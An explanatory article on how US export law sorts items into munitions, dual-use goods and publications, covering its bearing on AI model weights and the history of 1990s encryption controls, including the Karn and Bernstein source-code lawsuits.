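# How legal classification as munition, dual-use item or publication shapes AI model governance

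## What munition, dual-use item and publication mean in export law

Export control law governs which goods, software and technical information may leave a country or reach foreign nationals, and on what terms. United States law sorts these into three groups. Munitions are weapons and the information closely tied to them, and the State Department controls their export. Dual-use items have both civilian and military uses, and the Commerce Department controls their export. Material that is already public is mostly exempt from both departments' controls. Officials designed the system for discrete transfers between known parties, such as a crate of parts or a set of drawings, and have since had to fit encryption programs, gun files, hacking tools and AI models into it. A file's group determines which department its owner deals with and whether the owner may post it online without permission.

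### What an AI developer can hand over

An AI model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights. A training program adjusts the weights in many small steps until the model produces useful output. To run the model, a computer also needs the architecture, the plan for combining the weights with an input to calculate an answer. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a June 2026 Harvard Law Review essay on a model made by Anthropic, defines the weights and architecture together as the entire working model. Anyone who has both, and enough hardware, can run the model without the developer.

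What a developer gives an outsider therefore matters a great deal. A developer might send the weights to a business partner. According to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, a hostile recipient of weights could run the model without restrictions, modify it for malicious purposes, or study it to build a competitor. Most commercial developers instead keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. The customer sends a prompt over the internet, and the server returns text. The Harvard Law Review essay stresses that this customer never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. Models available only in this way are called closed-weight models. Other developers post the weights on a public website, which makes the model open-weight. Every downloader then gets what the business partner got, and the developer has no practical way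 to call the copies back.

For export purposes, sending a model's weights to a partner resembles shipping a product, answering prompts resembles providing a service, and posting weights resembles publishing, even though the three can feel identical to a person typing questions. A hosted model's answer may also contain controlled information, such as a design for a missile part, whatever the legal status of the model.

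### The two control lists

The Arms Export Control Act empowers the President to designate "defense articles", the legal term for munitions, and the President has delegated that power to the Secretary of State. The State Department keeps the resulting US Munitions List with the Defense Department's concurrence. The accompanying rules are the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Stony Brook University's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* summarises the list's opening categories as firearms, guns and armament, ammunition, and launch vehicles and missiles.

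The legal term "munition" covers more than the everyday word "weapon". Under the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022), a defense article can be technical data, which is information required to design, make, operate or repair a listed item. Technical data also includes software directly related to such an item. A production drawing for a missile fin can therefore be a munition, just as the fin is. General scientific and engineering principles of the kind universities teach are not technical data.

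An item can be on the Munitions List because an entry names it or because it falls under a catch-all paragraph for things "specially designed" for a controlled purpose. The catch-all does not cover software developed for general use rather than for a particular weapon or type of equipment, provided that documents from the time of development show this. The State Department can also add an item that gives a critical military or intelligence advantage, and Category XXI holds such items until a proper entry exists. The buyer's intended use is not, by itself, a factor, so a listed rifle scope is still a munition if the buyer wants it for birdwatching.

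An owner who cannot tell whether an item is on the munitions list can submit a commodity jurisdiction request to the State Department. *General Policies and Processes*, in the online federal regulations (eCFR), describes the procedure. The department consults the Defense and Commerce Departments, considers the item's form, function, performance and development history, and must give the applicant a preliminary response within ten working days.

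Dual-use items come under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An agency of the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), writes and enforces these rules, and its authority comes from a 2018 statute, the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* covers every item located in the United States, every item of US origin wherever it is, and some foreign-made items that depend on US parts or technology. It excludes items that another department, such as State, controls exclusively. An item can be "subject to the EAR" and still need no licence. Whether it needs one depends largely on its place in the Commerce Control List, its destination, who will use it and for what purpose.

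Publications, the third group, are defined by whether they have been made available to the public. The two control lists describe what an item is or can do, but export law has no list of publications. The same page of engineering data can therefore stop being controlled once it is published, even though its content is unchanged.

### Reading a control number

Each entry on the Commerce Control List has a five-character Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The ECCN for encryption software is 5D002, which breaks down as follows under the key that BIS publishes.

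| Character | Meaning in 5D002 | What else could stand there |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Telecommunications and information security | Ten categories, from 0 (nuclear and miscellaneous) to 9 (aerospace); 4 is computers |
| D | Software | A equipment, B test and production equipment, C materials, E technology |
| 0 | National security reasons for control | 1 missile technology, 2 nuclear, 3 chemical and biological, 6 military items, 9 anti-terrorism and similar |
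| 0 | No special flag | 9 marks a control that the United States applies on its own because of a proliferation concern |
| 2 | Place in the sequence of entries | Any other digit |

In a classification number, the letter D marks software, which means programs, and E marks technology, which means information necessary for the development, production or use of a controlled item. An encryption program belongs in 5D002, and the know-how for building encryption products belongs in 5E002. Model weights fit neither group well, because a computer runs them like a program, but no programmer wrote them as instructions. BIS placed certain model weights in group E in January 2025, when it created the number 4E091 for them. In May 2025 it announced that it was rescinding the rule behind that number, but the number was still in the regulations in August 2026.

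The choice of E mattered because the BIS rules on disclosure to foreigners inside the United States apply to technology and to source code, the version of a program that people write and read, but not to object code, the version that a machine executes. If weights are technology, a developer has to consider which of its engineers may handle them, whereas if they are more like object code, a foreign engineer in its California office can work with them without an export taking place.

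Items that are subject to the EAR but match no entry on the list, such as an ordinary office chair, get the label EAR99. BIS's *Classify your item* explains that they need no licence in most situations, though they may need one for a prohibited user, use or destination. EAR99 items are still controlled because they remain within BIS's jurisdiction, whereas published items are outside it.

### Exports, releases and licences

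Under US rules, an export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States in any manner. If a company in California emails a design file on the Commerce Control List to an office in Lisbon, it has exported the file. If the Lisbon office then forwards the file to Nairobi, that is a reexport, and US rules still apply.

A release happens when somebody reveals technology or source code to a foreign person by letting them inspect it or telling them about it. The company releases the file if it lets a visiting Brazilian engineer read it on a screen. If the visit takes place in California, the release is also a deemed export to Brazil, even though nothing has left the building. In a 2016 rule that the Harvard Law Review essay cites, BIS explained that a brief glimpse of an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not one either. Under the BIS rules, storing an unclassified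 file on a foreign server is not an export if end-to-end encryption of an adequate standard protects the file and the company does not deliberately keep it in a country under a US arms embargo.

According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, the EAR determines a foreign person's nationality by their most recent citizenship or permanent residency, while the ITAR counts every country where the person holds or has held citizenship, or holds permanent residency. A deemed export to an engineer who was born in Iran and later became a Canadian citizen is therefore an export to Canada under the EAR, but to both Canada and Iran under the ITAR.

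A licence is official permission for a specific transaction, as when BIS allows the company to send its file to one named factory in Vietnam. A licence exception is a standing permission in the EAR for anyone who meets its conditions. Exporters of many encryption products, for instance, rely on License Exception ENC. The ITAR equivalent is called an exemption. Without one, an exporter needs State Department approval for every export of a defense article. Most EAR licence requirements, by contrast, apply only to certain combinations of item and country.

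BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an is-informed letter, which covers a stated transaction even if similar transactions by others need no licence. The best-known example in AI is the letter of 12 June 2026, in which the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before foreign nationals could access its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. BIS can send such letters confidentially, and doing so is much faster than creating a new ECCN because BIS does not have to amend the Commerce Control List first.

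### Two rules for public material

Both departments exempt public information, for practical and constitutional reasons. Controlling widely available facts would be futile and would hinder research and public debate. But the departments wrote different tests: the ITAR exempts what is in the "public domain", and the EAR exempts what is "published". eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* gives the current wording of the EAR provision.

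| | ITAR, "public domain" (22 C.F.R. § 120.34) | EAR, "published" (15 C.F.R. § 734.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Test | "published and which is generally accessible or available to the public", through a listed channel | Unclassified, and "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination" |
| Subject matter | "Information" | "Technology" or "software" |
| Channels | A closed list of eight, among them bookstores, libraries, patents, open conferences in the United States, and university research | Examples only, after the words "such as": subscriptions, libraries, open conferences anywhere, public dissemination in any form |
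| Posting on the internet | Not on the list; "public release" in any form counts only after approval by the government agency concerned | On the list, if the site is open to the public |
| Manuscripts sent to a journal | Not on the list | Exempt, if the author intends publication |
| Types of file that stay under control after publication | None named | Certain encryption software; files ready for a machine to make a gun or its frame or receiver |

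The row on the internet matters most for software. Under the EAR, a private person can make something public, while under the ITAR the government may have to agree first. Suppose an engineer writes up a technique that is on the Commerce Control List and puts the article on a personal website, free for anyone to copy. The article now meets the EAR test and is no longer subject to the EAR. If the technique is on the Munitions List, posting the article may itself be a violation, because the engineer had no approval for a public release.

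How firmly the ITAR requires that agreement is disputed. The State Department has maintained that its rules have always required people to get authorization before releasing controlled technical data. Export Law Blog replied that the department had taken a very different position in the 1990s, when the encryption developer Daniel Bernstein sued it on free-speech grounds and its lawyers wanted to show how much he was still free to say. The EAR exemption explicitly names software. The ITAR exemption applies less clearly to software, because it covers "information" and other parts of the ITAR deal with software separately.

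Officials decided that certain encryption and gun files were too useful to release from control merely because someone had posted them, so they excluded both from the EAR exemption. Neither exclusion mentions model weights.

Other countries make similar distinctions. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996, is an agreement among 42 states, including the United States and Russia, to maintain national export controls on common lists of arms and dual-use goods. Its *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) exempts dual-use technology, and software generally, that is "in the public domain", which here means available without restrictions on further dissemination. Copyrighted material can still qualify, according to the definition quoted in Privacy International's *Open-source software*. In its own dual-use list, the EU (2025) also exempts public-domain information.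 The international test is thus much closer to the EAR's than to the ITAR's.

Under a note in the BIS rules, a printed book of encryption source code is not subject to the EAR, but the same code on a disk is, unless it meets extra conditions for publicly available code. A programmer can learn the method from either, but a computer can use the disk at once, while somebody would have to type in or scan the book. Source code conveys ideas to people who can read it, and people who cannot read it can still run it to perform a task. The control lists were made for things and the public-information rules for texts, so a file that is both raises a recurring question of how to treat it, which officials first had to answer for cryptography.

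## Cryptography as a munition and its move to the Commerce list, 1976–1996

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Its main users were once soldiers and diplomats, and the State Department therefore controlled it as a munition under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. Category XIII(b) of the Munitions List, under auxiliary military equipment, covered hardware and software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information". That description applied equally to an army's cipher machine and a word processor that could encrypt its own files.

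The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter in a study of US cryptography policy, identified two purposes behind the controls. The first was to delay the spread of strong encryption abroad, because American agencies gather intelligence by intercepting foreign communications. The second was to give the government influence over the industry. Companies seeking permission to export had to show officials in detail how their products worked, and officials could press for changes before approving the export.

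### Licences and commodity jurisdiction

Until 1983 every export of a cryptographic product needed its own State Department licence. The department then began to issue distribution licences, which let a company supply many customers under one approval. By 1990 it had also given the Commerce Department control over exports of all products that only checked a user's identity or detected tampering. A company whose product kept information secret still had to apply for a munitions licence or file a commodity jurisdiction request asking the State Department to assign the product to Commerce.

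The department decided these requests product by product. When it moved a program to the Commerce list as a dual-use item, it usually moved only the object code. The source code, which a foreign buyer could modify more easily, stayed on the Munitions List.

Officials told the National Research Council that they approved nearly all applications, and did so within weeks. Companies answered that they had first spent much longer negotiating changes with the National Security Agency (NSA), which assessed each product's security risk, and that they did not file applications they expected to fail. If both accounts are true, the high approval rate is poor evidence that the system was lenient. One company waited more than a year for permission to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices, although its government contacts had predicted routine approval.

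Munition status also tied encryption to sanctions policy. When an American bank wanted to use encryption at a branch in China, the State Department delayed the export because of China's human rights record, and the contract went to a Swiss firm. The software would have protected an American company, but the department had to treat the sale like an arms sale to China.

### How weak a 40-bit key was

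Companies could most easily get a product off the Munitions List by weakening its encryption. Under a 1992 agreement with the Software Publishers Association, mass-market software moved automatically to the Commerce list if it used the RC2 or RC4 cipher with a 40-bit key. To check a product, the State Department sent the company test data and a key, then compared the encrypted result with the known answer. The National Research Council committee looked for a technical analysis behind the 40-bit figure, found none, and thought it most likely came from a political compromise.

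An attacker who knows no shortcut can try one key after another until the message makes sense. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), the government's standard cipher for unclassified data, used a 56-bit key, which has 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as many. A 128-bit key, which some American products already offered to domestic customers, has 2⁸⁸, or about 3 × 10²⁶, times as many as a 40-bit key.

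In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, at the French institute INRIA, used about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers to find a 40-bit key in eight days. In January 1996 an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also found one in eight days, using a single $83,000 graphics computer that tested about 830,000 keys a second. Microsoft's *Symmetric Key Length* describes a machine that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built in 1998 for less than $250,000. It tested 92 billion keys a second and broke a DES message in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of the possible keys. The table applies both speeds to all three key lengths.

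| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try all at 830,000 a second | Time to try all at 92 billion a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 15 days | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 2,750 years | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ years | 1.2 × 10²⁰ years |

On average, an attacker finds the key after trying half the possible keys. The comparison also assumes that each trial takes the same time for every cipher. That is only roughly right, but the gaps between the rows are so large that it hardly matters.

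Experts disagreed about how long a commercial key should be. IEEE's *Minimal key lengths for symmetric ciphers for commercial security* (1996) reported that seven cryptographers and computer scientists hired by the Business Software Alliance recommended at least 75 bits immediately, and 90 bits for data that had to stay safe for 20 years. The National Research Council committee thought 56 bits would be enough for most businesses for the next decade, since only very well-funded attackers could search that many keys, but the 1998 machine made that forecast obsolete within two years.

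No law limited the strength of encryption inside the United States, but the export limit weakened products there too. Netscape sold a boxed version of its web browser with keys of up to 128 bits. Foreigners could download the free internet version, so Netscape restricted it to exportable strength. Most Americans used this version because it was easier to get. Other companies shipped one weak version worldwide to avoid the cost of marketing and supporting two.

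### Pretty Good Privacy

These controls were designed for exporters with a product to sell, but Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, gave away his email encryption program, Pretty Good Privacy (PGP). PGP used public-key cryptography, in which a sender encrypts a message with the recipient's published key, and only the recipient's matching private key can decrypt it. Users vouched for one another's published keys, so strangers could write to each other securely without first meeting to agree on a secret.

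In June 1991 somebody posted PGP to USENET, a worldwide network of discussion groups. Zimmermann maintained throughout that he had not put it on the internet, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996), and he had said that nobody should download it outside the United States. Federal prosecutors in California nevertheless investigated him for three years over possible export violations. Arthur, science correspondent of the Independent, reported that unlicensed export carried a maximum penalty of 51 months in prison.

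It was unclear whether posting a program online counted as an export. In the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Software Writer Won’t Be Prosecuted*, Simson Garfinkel, who had written a book about PGP, complained that the government had still given no clear ruling. The National Research Council committee also found no formal guidance, only a State Department letter of March 1994 to one lawyer. The department apparently accepted posting if the host computer admitted only users in the United States and Canada. It also seemed to accept posting a file in a directory whose name changed every few minutes, if a public notice gave the directory's current name and limited use to those two countries. Such letters did not bind the department, even in its dealings with the people who received them.

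The prosecutors dropped the case against Zimmermann on 11 January 1996. Their letter, which his lawyer published in *News Release* (Dubois, 1996), confirmed that Zimmermann would not face charges over the 1991 posting. They gave no reasons, so the question of internet posting remained open.

By then PGP's source code had also been published as a printed book. According to the blog phreak.fm (2026), a reader anywhere could buy it, scan the pages with character-recognition software and have working code within hours. The blog suggests that the government did not want to argue before a judge that printed pages were munitions. That is plausible, but the prosecutors never said so. The State Department had already cleared the textbook *Applied Cryptography* for export but refused to clear a disk with the same code, and the engineer Philip Karn was challenging that refusal in court.

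Cryptographers ridiculed the distinction between book and disk, asking whether officials thought terrorists could not type. The National Research Council committee saw some logic in it, because typing in the code gives an adversary an extra chance to make mistakes, and officials who want to deny a capability have to rely on many partial obstacles. The committee also reasoned that two copies of PGP abroad would threaten nobody, but 20 million might. The regulations had no test for the number of users, so the government could only prohibit all unlicensed exports. The committee still thought the system looked "manifestly ridiculous" when officials pushed it to an extreme.

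### Demand, foreign products and key escrow

American companies made about half their information technology sales abroad, and they argued that export controls were causing them to lose customers to foreign rivals. One survey put known losses at $160 million in 1993, while the Business Software Alliance said that $6–9 billion in revenue was at risk. The National Research Council could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. Lost sales were hard to count because some foreign customers never invited American companies to bid, and those who rejected a product may have had several reasons. The Council's committee was confident only that losses were at least a few hundred million dollars a year, and it expected them to grow.

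Companies also pointed to the supply of encryption from other countries. Trusted Information Systems, a security company, had counted 450 foreign products when it briefed the committee. By 30 March 1996 it had identified 1,181 products worldwide, but this figure includes American products, so comparing the two does not show how much foreign supply grew. A listing also did not mean that a product was good, or even on sale. When the survey listed just over 800 products, the company had brochures for all of them but had obtained fewer than one in ten. Committee members who read some of the foreign brochures found serious weaknesses, including a British product that accepted single-character keys, but they had no reason to think comparable American products were better on average.

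A January 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found no foreign general-purpose software with encryption built in. Most customers wanted encryption inside a program they already used, and American companies dominated the market for such programs, so the committee accepted that export controls had slowed the use of encryption abroad. It also thought that the controls could not contain the knowledge behind encryption, and that foreign companies would eventually supply such software themselves.

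Officials had hoped to resolve the dilemma through key escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of each key and hands it over when the government has legal authority to read the messages. The government issued an Escrowed Encryption Standard, and in August 1995 it proposed to move software with keys of up to 64 bits to the Commerce list if users' keys were "properly escrowed". Companies and their customers opposed the standard, and some refused to adopt it, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the full report of the same study. The committee recommended that the government progressively relax export controls but not abolish them, and that it make products with 56-bit DES easily exportable at once, with no escrow condition.

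In a memorandum of 15 November, published in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, President Clinton (1996) justified the transfer to Commerce by citing the growing civilian use of encryption, the economic importance of the market, and his view that Commerce could control exports without harming foreign policy. In an executive order of the same day, he rejected the argument that foreign supply justified looser controls. His officials still pursued escrow, which they now also called key recovery, and offered easier exports to companies that would build it.

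### What the order and the rules moved

A presidential memorandum directed the transfer of encryption items from the Munitions List to the Commerce Control List, and Executive Order 13026, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996), set the conditions under which Commerce would control them. Key-escrow products moved first, under a rule published in the Federal Register (1996) on 13 December. The State and Commerce departments published matching rules for the remaining items on 30 December, and these took effect immediately.

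The Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996) rewrote Category XIII(b). The Munitions List kept encryption specifically designed, adapted or modified for military use, including command, control and intelligence. It also kept military code-breaking systems and military equipment that generates the codes for frequency-hopping radios. Everything else in the category went to Commerce. This division did not depend on a cipher's strength, so a commercial product with a 128-bit key moved to Commerce and a weak cipher built for an army stayed on the Munitions List.

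In *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), the Bureau of Export Administration, the predecessor of BIS, placed the items in three existing entries on the Commerce list: equipment and components in 5A002, programs in 5D002, and the know-how for developing, producing or using either in 5E002. It revised these entries and added a new reason for control, "EI", for encryption items. An item with that label needed a licence for every destination except Canada, an unusually wide requirement for the Commerce list.

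### Controlled for what it does

The exemption for published material would have let anyone free an encryption program from export control by posting it. Clinton's order prevented this by telling officials not to treat encryption software as "technology", on the grounds that its export needed control because of its "functional capacity, rather than because of any possible informational value".

The Bureau of Export Administration wrote this claim into its regulations. It kept encryption software in 5D002 subject to the EAR even when the software was publicly available, and withdrew the exemptions for fundamental research and university teaching. For licensing purposes, it treated this software like equipment in 5A002, but without the licence exceptions available for that equipment.

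Know-how remained exempt from the EAR, so a published paper describing a new cipher was not covered, but a working program for the same cipher was. The bureau required Americans to get a licence before helping foreigners develop or manufacture controlled encryption abroad. It added that teaching or discussing cryptography, even with foreigners present, did not by itself show an intention to give such help.

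The functional argument is convincing for object code, which performs the same function as an encryption chip even for a user who understands nothing about the cipher. It is weaker for source code, which programmers also read. The bureau exempted printed source code but reserved the right to control print that a machine could scan, in effect conceding that printed code could be functional too. Karn and Bernstein had already sued over whether the Constitution allowed the government to disregard the informational value of source code, and the law professor Peter Junger soon did the same.

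Treating software as equipment favoured exporters in one respect. The bureau defined the export of encryption software as sending it out of the country, or transferring it to a foreign embassy or affiliate inside the United States. A company that showed its source code to a foreign engineer in California was therefore not exporting it. In 2025, BIS instead classified model weights as technology.

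The definition also settled whether posting encryption software on the internet was an export, which the Zimmermann investigation had left open. It now counted as one if foreigners could reach the site, unless the person who posted it took adequate precautions. The site had to check that each requesting computer was in the United States, warn the user that the software was export-controlled, and obtain an acknowledgement. Alternatively, the person could get the bureau's written approval for other safeguards.

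### The price of easier exports

The Bureau of Export Administration sorted the transferred products into four groups. How easily a company could export strong encryption depended largely on whether it was willing to build key recovery.

| Product | What the exporter had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mass-market software, typically with 40-bit keys | Submit it for a one-time review, of 7 or 15 working days | Treatment like other mass-market software |
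| Product with key recovery, of any key length | Pass a one-time review and name an acceptable agent to hold the keys | Export without individual licences, except to seven countries |
| Product with keys of up to 56 bits and no key recovery | Pass a review, submit a plan for building or selling key recovery, and report progress every six months | The same freedom, but only until the end of 1998 |
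| Anything else | Apply for a licence | Case-by-case decision |

The seven countries were Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. The second and third groups depended on a new licence exception called KMI, for "key management infrastructure".

A key recovery product's encryption had to stay inoperable until officials with legal authority could recover the key without the user's cooperation or knowledge. Each encrypted output had to identify the agent who held the key, and the product had to resist attempts to disable these features. The agent had to produce a key within two hours of a lawful government request and show that its staff were trustworthy through criminal record and credit checks or a security clearance. A company could act as its own agent if it met the same conditions.

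Companies that wanted only the 56-bit relief also had to commit to this programme. Their senior management had to submit a letter setting out milestones for key recovery, and the bureau could refuse to renew the exception if they fell behind. The National Research Council, by contrast, had recommended free export of 56-bit products without any such commitment. *President Takes First Steps Towards Clipper 3.1.1* (1996), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, objected that key recovery would create a global surveillance system without privacy safeguards. It added that international communications would remain vulnerable because the leading American products still had to conform to export controls.

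Both departments said that controls would continue. The Department of State wrote that the decision "does not result in the decontrol of any of these items". The Bureau of Export Administration said the transfer continued existing controls and did not newly curtail exports. State Department licences for the transferred items lapsed on 30 December. Their holders could ship what remained under them, but companies with pending applications had to file again at Commerce.

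A dual-use classification normally gave exporters several protections that a munitions classification did not. The National Research Council had listed these protections earlier in 1996, and the new rules gave encryption few of them.

| | Munitions List | Commerce list, ordinary item | Commerce list, encryption from December 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for a licence decision | No limit | 120 days at most | Exporters told to allow 40 days |
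| Grounds for refusal | Very general, such as the national interest | Specific, such as likely diversion to a banned country | National security and foreign policy, case by case |
| Comparable foreign products | State may consider them | Commerce must consider them | Commerce may consider them |
| Review by a judge | None | Available | No new right under the order; foreign supply kept out of court |

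Clinton justified the last two restrictions by saying that any inquiry into foreign products could expose classified information. The order also gave the Justice Department, which had an interest in wiretaps and criminal investigations, a vote on the committees that reviewed encryption exports. But exporters gained a timetable and, for qualifying products, a one-time review in place of repeated licences.

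The administration kept this approach for most commercial encryption until January 2000, when the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed the export of encryption of any strength to non-government users.

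## The court cases over source code and the release of public encryption code, 1995–2000

While control over encryption exports was moving from the State Department to the Commerce Department, three Americans went to court over source code. Philip Karn wanted to export a disk, Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish a cipher he had invented, and Peter Junger wanted to post teaching examples on a course website. Each argued that source code was speech and that the licence requirement violated the First Amendment's protection of speech. The judges disagreed at least as much about which legal test to apply as about the code itself.

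### Three tests for a restriction on speech

American courts usually begin with the government's reason for restricting speech. If the government objects to what a speaker is communicating, the restriction is content-based and gets strict scrutiny, which few restrictions survive. The judge presumes that the restriction is invalid, and the government must prove that it serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to that interest.

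If the government's reason for restricting speech has nothing to do with its content, the judge applies intermediate scrutiny. The usual authority is *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on burning draft cards even though people burned them in protest. The restriction must be within the government's constitutional power, further an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and limit speech no more than that interest requires.

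Licensing raises a separate problem. A rule that makes people get official permission before they speak is a prior restraint, and US courts presume that it is unconstitutional. An official with wide discretion can refuse speakers he dislikes or simply delay them, and speakers may censor themselves to stay in his favour. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court set out three safeguards for such schemes:

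- The official must decide within a short, fixed time.
- A court must be able to review the decision promptly.
- The government must go to court to stop the speech, and must prove its case there.

A court that applies *Freedman* can strike down a licensing scheme for lacking adequate safeguards, even if the scheme's purpose is neutral. The plaintiff therefore does not have to show that officials dislike his ideas, and the court does not have to weigh national security against free speech.

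### Karn's book and disk

In February 1994 Karn asked the State Department whether it controlled *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that prints source code for several ciphers in Part Five. The department answered within three weeks that it did not, but warned that this answer did not cover disks of the code. Karn then asked about a disk containing the code from Part Five, and the department classified it as a munition. After two internal appeals, the U.S. Department of State (1995) confirmed the decision in a letter to Karn, who sued that September.

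Karn first argued that treating the book and the disk differently was arbitrary. Charles Richey, a federal district judge in Washington, refused to consider this claim because he read the Arms Export Control Act as barring courts from reviewing the designation of an item as a defense article (Richey, 1996, *Karn v. US Dept. of State*). Karn replied that the bar protected only the wording of the Munitions List, and that a judge could still decide whether a particular disk fell under the list. Richey found this reading strained and feared that every disappointed exporter would sue. He added that the statute then governing dual-use items also excluded such review. A move to Commerce would therefore not have helped Karn on this point, although the National Research Council had counted access to a judge among Commerce's advantages.

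Karn also argued that the code was already in the public domain. The State Department answered that the public-domain exemption covered only technical data, while the Munitions List covered encryption software separately. Richey accepted that interpretation as reasonable. Encryption code sold in bookshops could therefore still need an export licence on disk.

Richey did consider the First Amendment claim, because the statute could not bar constitutional claims. He assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment protected source code with a programmer's explanatory comments. In a footnote he declined to rule on code without comments, describing source code as "merely a means of commanding a computer to perform a function".

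Richey then applied intermediate scrutiny. The government wanted to stop foreign intelligence targets from hiding their communications, a purpose unrelated to any idea on the disk. Karn objected that the ciphers were either already available abroad or so weak that the National Security Agency could break them. Richey considered this a disagreement with the President's foreign policy and declined to examine it. He was satisfied that more encryption products would be available abroad without the restriction, and that Karn could still spread the same information in any form a machine could not read.

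Richey applied a lenient version of intermediate scrutiny, because he did not require the government to show that controlling Karn's disk would achieve anything. His finding that the distinction between book and disk was rational had stronger support, since Karn conceded that using the printed code took more time and effort.

Richey did not apply the *Freedman* safeguards in the decision. Karn challenged the rules on technical data as a prior restraint, but the department had not applied those rules to his disk, and Richey held that he had no standing to raise the challenge. Regulation of encryption exports moved to Commerce while Karn's appeal was pending, and in 1997 the appeals court sent the case back to the district court.

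### Bernstein's cipher

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Bernstein noticed that the Munitions List controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which programmers use to detect errors and tampering. A hash function turns an input of any length into an output of fixed length, and it is one-way if nobody can recover the input from the output. Bernstein wrote Snuffle, a program that turns a one-way hash function into a cipher, partly to show that the distinction was absurd. The source code took up fewer than four printed pages and omitted the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until somebody added one.

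In 1992 Daniel Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish Snuffle, his encryption program, and the department classified it as a munition. He could not tell whether that answer covered his academic paper on the method, so in July 1993 he asked separately about the paper, two source files and two sets of instructions in English. In October the department replied that all five were defense articles. It corrected itself about the paper only in June 1995, more than a year and a half later and four months after he had sued.

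Marilyn Hall Patel, a federal district judge in San Francisco, heard Bernstein's case. In April 1996 she ruled that source code was speech under the First Amendment, which no American court had held before, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (1996). In December, Patel (1996), in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*, held that the licensing of encryption under the Munitions List was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The government had argued that its rules could not be a prior restraint because they were content-neutral. Patel replied that this misunderstood the doctrine, because an official with enough discretion can burden speech just by delaying a decision. She accepted that most of the ITAR was a general law about defence goods, but thought the encryption entry was aimed at a field of scientific research.

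Three weeks later the Commerce Department took over encryption export controls, and Bernstein had to challenge a new set of rules. Patel struck those down too in August 1997. The government's lawyers had conceded at the hearing that, because printed code was exempt, the rules would hold back only less skilled foreigners, and she thought this defeated their purpose. Her injunction protected Bernstein and anyone who wanted to use, discuss or publish his program, but it never took practical effect because it was stayed while the government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states.

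On 6 May 1999 a panel upheld her decision by two votes to one. Fletcher (1999), in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, first considered whether Bernstein could attack the rules as a whole, in a "facial challenge", without applying for a licence. Bernstein could do so if officials had broad discretion and the rules were closely connected with expression. The broad discretion was easy to show, because Commerce could refuse any export it thought inconsistent with national security or foreign policy.

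The connection with expression was harder to establish. Bernstein had filed statements from cryptographers and programmers that source code was the most precise way to set out a method of encryption, and Fletcher compared it to a mathematician's equations. The government replied that code, unlike a recipe or a blueprint, could control a machine directly. Fletcher answered that a computer cannot run source code until a compiler has translated it into object code, and that people write source code to be read. More fundamentally, she reasoned that a small degree of functionality could not remove the protection of speech, because the government could then require licenses for spoken words once computers could follow spoken commands.

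Fletcher then compared the Commerce rules with the *Freedman* safeguards. Officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, but the President had no deadline. An applicant who was refused could appeal inside the department, which had to answer only "within a reasonable time", and could not go to court. The rules therefore failed on both timing and judicial review, so she did not need to decide whether the government also had to bear the burden of going to court.

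Her opinion was narrower than its reputation. She wrote that much software is surely not expressive, gave no view on object code, and left open whether the rules deserved strict or intermediate scrutiny. She noted that the government had not invoked the rare exception for publications that would directly and immediately endanger national security. The remedy was broader than her reasoning because she would not rewrite the regulations line by line. She left in place Patel's declaration, which barred Commerce from applying its licensing rules for encryption software, devices and technology to anything Bernstein published.

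Thomas Nelson dissented. He considered source code a tool for building an encryption machine, even if academics occasionally discussed it, and he pointed out that Commerce also controlled hardware but not printed articles. He thought Bernstein might well win a challenge to the rules as applied to his own work, but could not have them struck down for everyone. Nelson was probably right that most people who download encryption code only want to use it. But the government had given the court no evidence of this, and Fletcher relied on that omission. The third judge, Myron Bright, joined Fletcher but saw merit in Nelson's point about function and suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

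The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion on 30 September 1999, less than five months after issuing it, because a majority of its active judges had voted to rehear the case before a larger panel (Hug, 1999, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*). The rehearing never took place. According to Bernstein's website, cr.yp.to, the government first added "a big exception to the regulations", and the case went back to Patel.

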